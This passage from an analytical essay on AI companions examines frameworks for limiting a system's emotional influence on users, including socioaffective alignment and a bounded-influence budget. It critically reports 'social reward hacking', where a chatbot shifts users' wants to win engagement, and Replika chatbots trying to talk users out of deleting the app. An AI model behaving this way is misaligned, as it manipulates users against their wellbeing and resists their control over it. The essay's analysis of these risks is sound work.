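| Replacement | What the company might do | What decides whether it is acceptable |
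|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell users that the old model tends to flatter people, and when it will go | Whether the information is true and complete, and whether users may ignore it |
| Train | Offer exercises in spotting flattery | Whether users chose to take part, and who decided what they should learn |
| Treat | Try to cure the attachment as a disorder | Whether there is a real disorder, a qualified clinician and explicit consent |
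| Pressure | Make the old model slower and harder to find until people give up | Whether the company has any right to wear its customers down |

Everyone at the meeting could agree with the manager's sentence while taking it to refer to a different row of the table. A company that informs its users can get the facts wrong, but users can dispute what it tells them. If it claims to provide treatment, it takes on duties that software companies seldom want.

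"Manipulate" fits the distancing example, and none of the four words describes it well. The developer tells the man nothing and doesn't teach him anything, and no clinician has examined him. He can't end the coldness by giving in, because he doesn't know what the developer wants. A company that called the policy "aligning users" could avoid noticing that it was manipulating them.

The replacement terms can be ambiguous too. "Train," for example, describes both what a hospital does with nurses and what an owner does with a dog. When a term is ambiguous, the company should describe the action itself, including what the user will see and whether she can decline.

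### The defence of "aligning humans with AI"

Most of what Shen and colleagues propose would still make sense after the substitution, because by "align" they mostly mean "inform" and "train". They object to research that treats people as a fixed source of instructions, and they want people to be able to recognise and stop risky AI behaviour. Part of their framework is about matching people's trust to a system's record. If a woman believes a chatbot's legal advice is right nine times in ten, but it is right six times in ten, aligning her with the AI means getting her to trust it less.

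People have to adapt to new tools, but the tools also have to be made safe. When cars arrived, pedestrians had to learn to look both ways, and cars still needed brakes. The review also found that researchers had concentrated on explaining particular AI decisions and had done much less to teach the general skills of understanding and criticising AI systems. Those skills matter for emotional influence. A teenager who knows that a chatbot's "I missed you" is a product of training can still enjoy reading it, but she is less likely to feel guilty about going out.

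The 2024 version is less reassuring where it lists, under society's reactions to AI, efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash". Shen and colleagues are classifying research there, not recommending a policy. Still, "manage potential backlash" could describe a company that answers complaints about a model or one that waits for people to stop complaining.

Later work shows how easily the idea can move from education to influence. *Co-Alignment* (2025) tested a method in which an AI system and its partner adapt to each other during a navigation task. The pairs succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. The partners were simulated people with no life outside the task, so they could gain only a higher score. A real person might navigate better but dislike how the system had changed her. The paper acknowledges that limits on AI influence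 over human thinking need wider discussion.

Shen and colleagues' aims are good, but "AI education" or "critical judgment" would describe most of them without suggesting that people should adjust to whatever companies release. Their term has the advantage of reminding engineers that a system's effect on people is part of the problem they have to solve. Two other proposals keep that advantage but apply "alignment" to the system instead of the user.

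### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a developer cannot judge whether an AI companion is aligned by looking at the model alone. The usual approach assumes that a user has stable goals and that her feedback shows how well the system meets them. A close relationship with the system can change both her goals and her feedback. If she grows fond of a chatbot, wants longer conversations with it and rates its replies more generously, it will seem increasingly well aligned with her even if the chatbot itself has not changed.

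Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social kind, the system uses emotional cues to change what a person wants or believes, in a way that brings longer conversations or better ratings but harms the person's long-term wellbeing. A companion that made a user doubt her friends, then comforted her about them, would be doing this. Kirk and colleagues stress that it can happen without anyone intending it.

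Their account also handles resistance to shutdown better than talk of minions does. They describe Replika chatbots that tried to dissuade users from deleting the app, and add that users' strong feelings can prevent a shutdown even when the chatbot doesn't plead. They treat this as a failure of corrigibility in the system, which affects users but doesn't mean that users need correcting.

The proposal is to assess whether a relationship with an AI supports three psychological needs: competence, autonomy, and relatedness (the experience of belonging and connection). These needs can conflict. A chatbot that drafts every difficult email for a shy man pleases him now but may leave him less able to write one himself later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some systems could make help a little harder to get so that people keep their skills. They don't say how much present comfort a user should give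 up for this, and they couldn't, because the answer depends on what that user wants from life.

They also call for "transparent oversight mechanisms for users' psychology", which would flag problematic patterns early and help users recognise influences they would reject on reflection. Much depends on who receives the flag. An app that shows the shy man he has stopped writing his own emails is informing him. But if only the company sees this, it could respond with anything from a kind question to secret distancing, and it would have to monitor his emotional life to do so. The paper doesn't settle who may act on the information.

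### Constructive Alignment

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment*, which would put numerical limits on a system's influence. They start from the view that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so a system that people use every day cannot avoid affecting what they want. The system may try to improve a person's wellbeing only within five constraints:

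- *Inner coherence.* It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence.* It should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

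Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If θ_t stands for her preferences at time t, E for an expected value and d for a measure of distance, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The gaps over the whole period must add up to no more than a budget, B. Suppose a woman's wish for a chatbot's company would stay at 2 out of 10 under the baseline, and a companion app raises it by half a point a week. Over four weeks the gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. An app that raised her score by 2 points in the first week and kept it there would have a gap of 2 every week, or 8 in total. With a budget of 6, only the gradual app is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at any one time. Both apps reach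 a gap of 2, so either both would meet the second limit or both would break it.

The budget also restricts how far an app can change a user's standards to win her approval, which reflective endorsement alone would not prevent.

However, a company would probably have to estimate the gap by comparing averages between groups of users, and averages can hide harm. If an app made half its users more sociable and the other half more withdrawn by the same amount, the average would not change and the app would appear to have no influence.

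The choice of baseline matters even more. In the distancing example, the developer's cooler replies count as a large influence if the baseline is the warm chatbot the man has known for a year. If the baseline is life without a chatbot, the same replies may bring him closer to that life and so count as reducing influence. A developer that picked its own baseline could make either policy look restrained. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and suggest that for education it might be a human tutor.

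They also make an exception for preferences that reflect serious harm, such as addiction or violence, where they argue that intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency. This is reasonable for someone who wants to stop gambling. But a developer that regards attachment to its chatbot as an addiction could use the exception to steer the man in the distancing example as much as it liked.

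### Who would set the limits

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point. They leave open the size of the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance, all of which someone would have to specify before the framework could protect anyone.

Developers have the data and can run the comparisons. But they also earn money from some kinds of influence and face lawsuits over others, so they have reasons to set too high a budget for engagement and to choose a baseline that makes their safety measures look better than they are.

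Users could set limits for themselves. A forum post, *How should AI alignment and autonomy preservation intersect in practice?*, suggests letting people see and override what a system has inferred about them, and having the system disclose its nudges. Its example is an inference that someone prefers cautious financial decisions. Overriding would be more valuable for an inference such as "becoming too attached", which the man in the distancing example would want to dispute. The post is framed as a question and doesn't report any tests. Its approach also works only for influence that the system can describe. Users could correct a false note about themselves but still couldn't see how they would have changed without the app.

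Regulators can require companies to measure influence, but a legal limit on how much a person may change would be crude, because it would treat harmful and beneficial changes alike. The same two-point shift might come from growing dependent on an AI companion or from discovering poetry.

It would make more sense to divide the work. The law could require measurement for products that people use often and confide in, which fits Kanwal and Tran's view that requirements should grow with a system's influence. Independent researchers could choose the baseline and check the results for subgroups as well as averages. Users would decide which changes they welcomed and could set tighter limits for themselves. The developer would still design the product but would no longer be the only one judging how much it had changed people.

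### Whether "safety" is a cover for liability

Some critics suspect that companies talk about safety and alignment when they are really worried about lawsuits. On this view, the legal motive determines what a company does, and the company would not have acted for users' sake alone. Companies often have both motives, so finding a legal one does little to prove the charge.

Much of the evidence fits either explanation. In February 2026, as GPT-4o's supporters filled the chat of a podcast he was on, Sam Altman said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", according to Fortune (2026). He could have been worried about the users or about the consequences for OpenAI. The sensitive triggers that The Decoder describes also fit both, because a company would accept false alarms whether it feared lawsuits or badly wanted to catch every emergency.

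Some of the evidence counts against the charge. OpenAI described emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in May 2025, months before families began to sue it over suicides, although it could have anticipated the lawsuits. Keeman and Keeman also found that the newer models they tested were less cautious than GPT-4o about giving advice, whereas lawyers trying to reduce a company's risk would normally want more caution. This finding comes from one automated test, so it is only modest evidence.

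The charge also fits "safety" better than "alignment". OpenAI used the language of safety to defend routing. But the staff member who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" was criticising the model, and it is hard to see how his remark would protect the company in court.

Better evidence would come from cases where concern for users and concern about legal risk would lead a company to act differently. Loneliness and lost sleep rarely lead to lawsuits, so a company that spends money to reduce them probably cares about more than its legal risk. The same is true of a company that drops a measure after a trial shows that it doesn't help users, even though the measure would have looked good to a jury. The charge that a company cares only about legal risk would gain support if it protected users only where they could sue, or never checked what happened to users it had flagged by mistake.

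Internal documents could settle whether "safety" was a pretext in particular cases. It would have been one if staff expected routing to do nothing for users and approved it on legal advice. If clinicians asked for routing and lawyers merely agreed, the accusation of pretext would be wrong, even if the policy was too broad.
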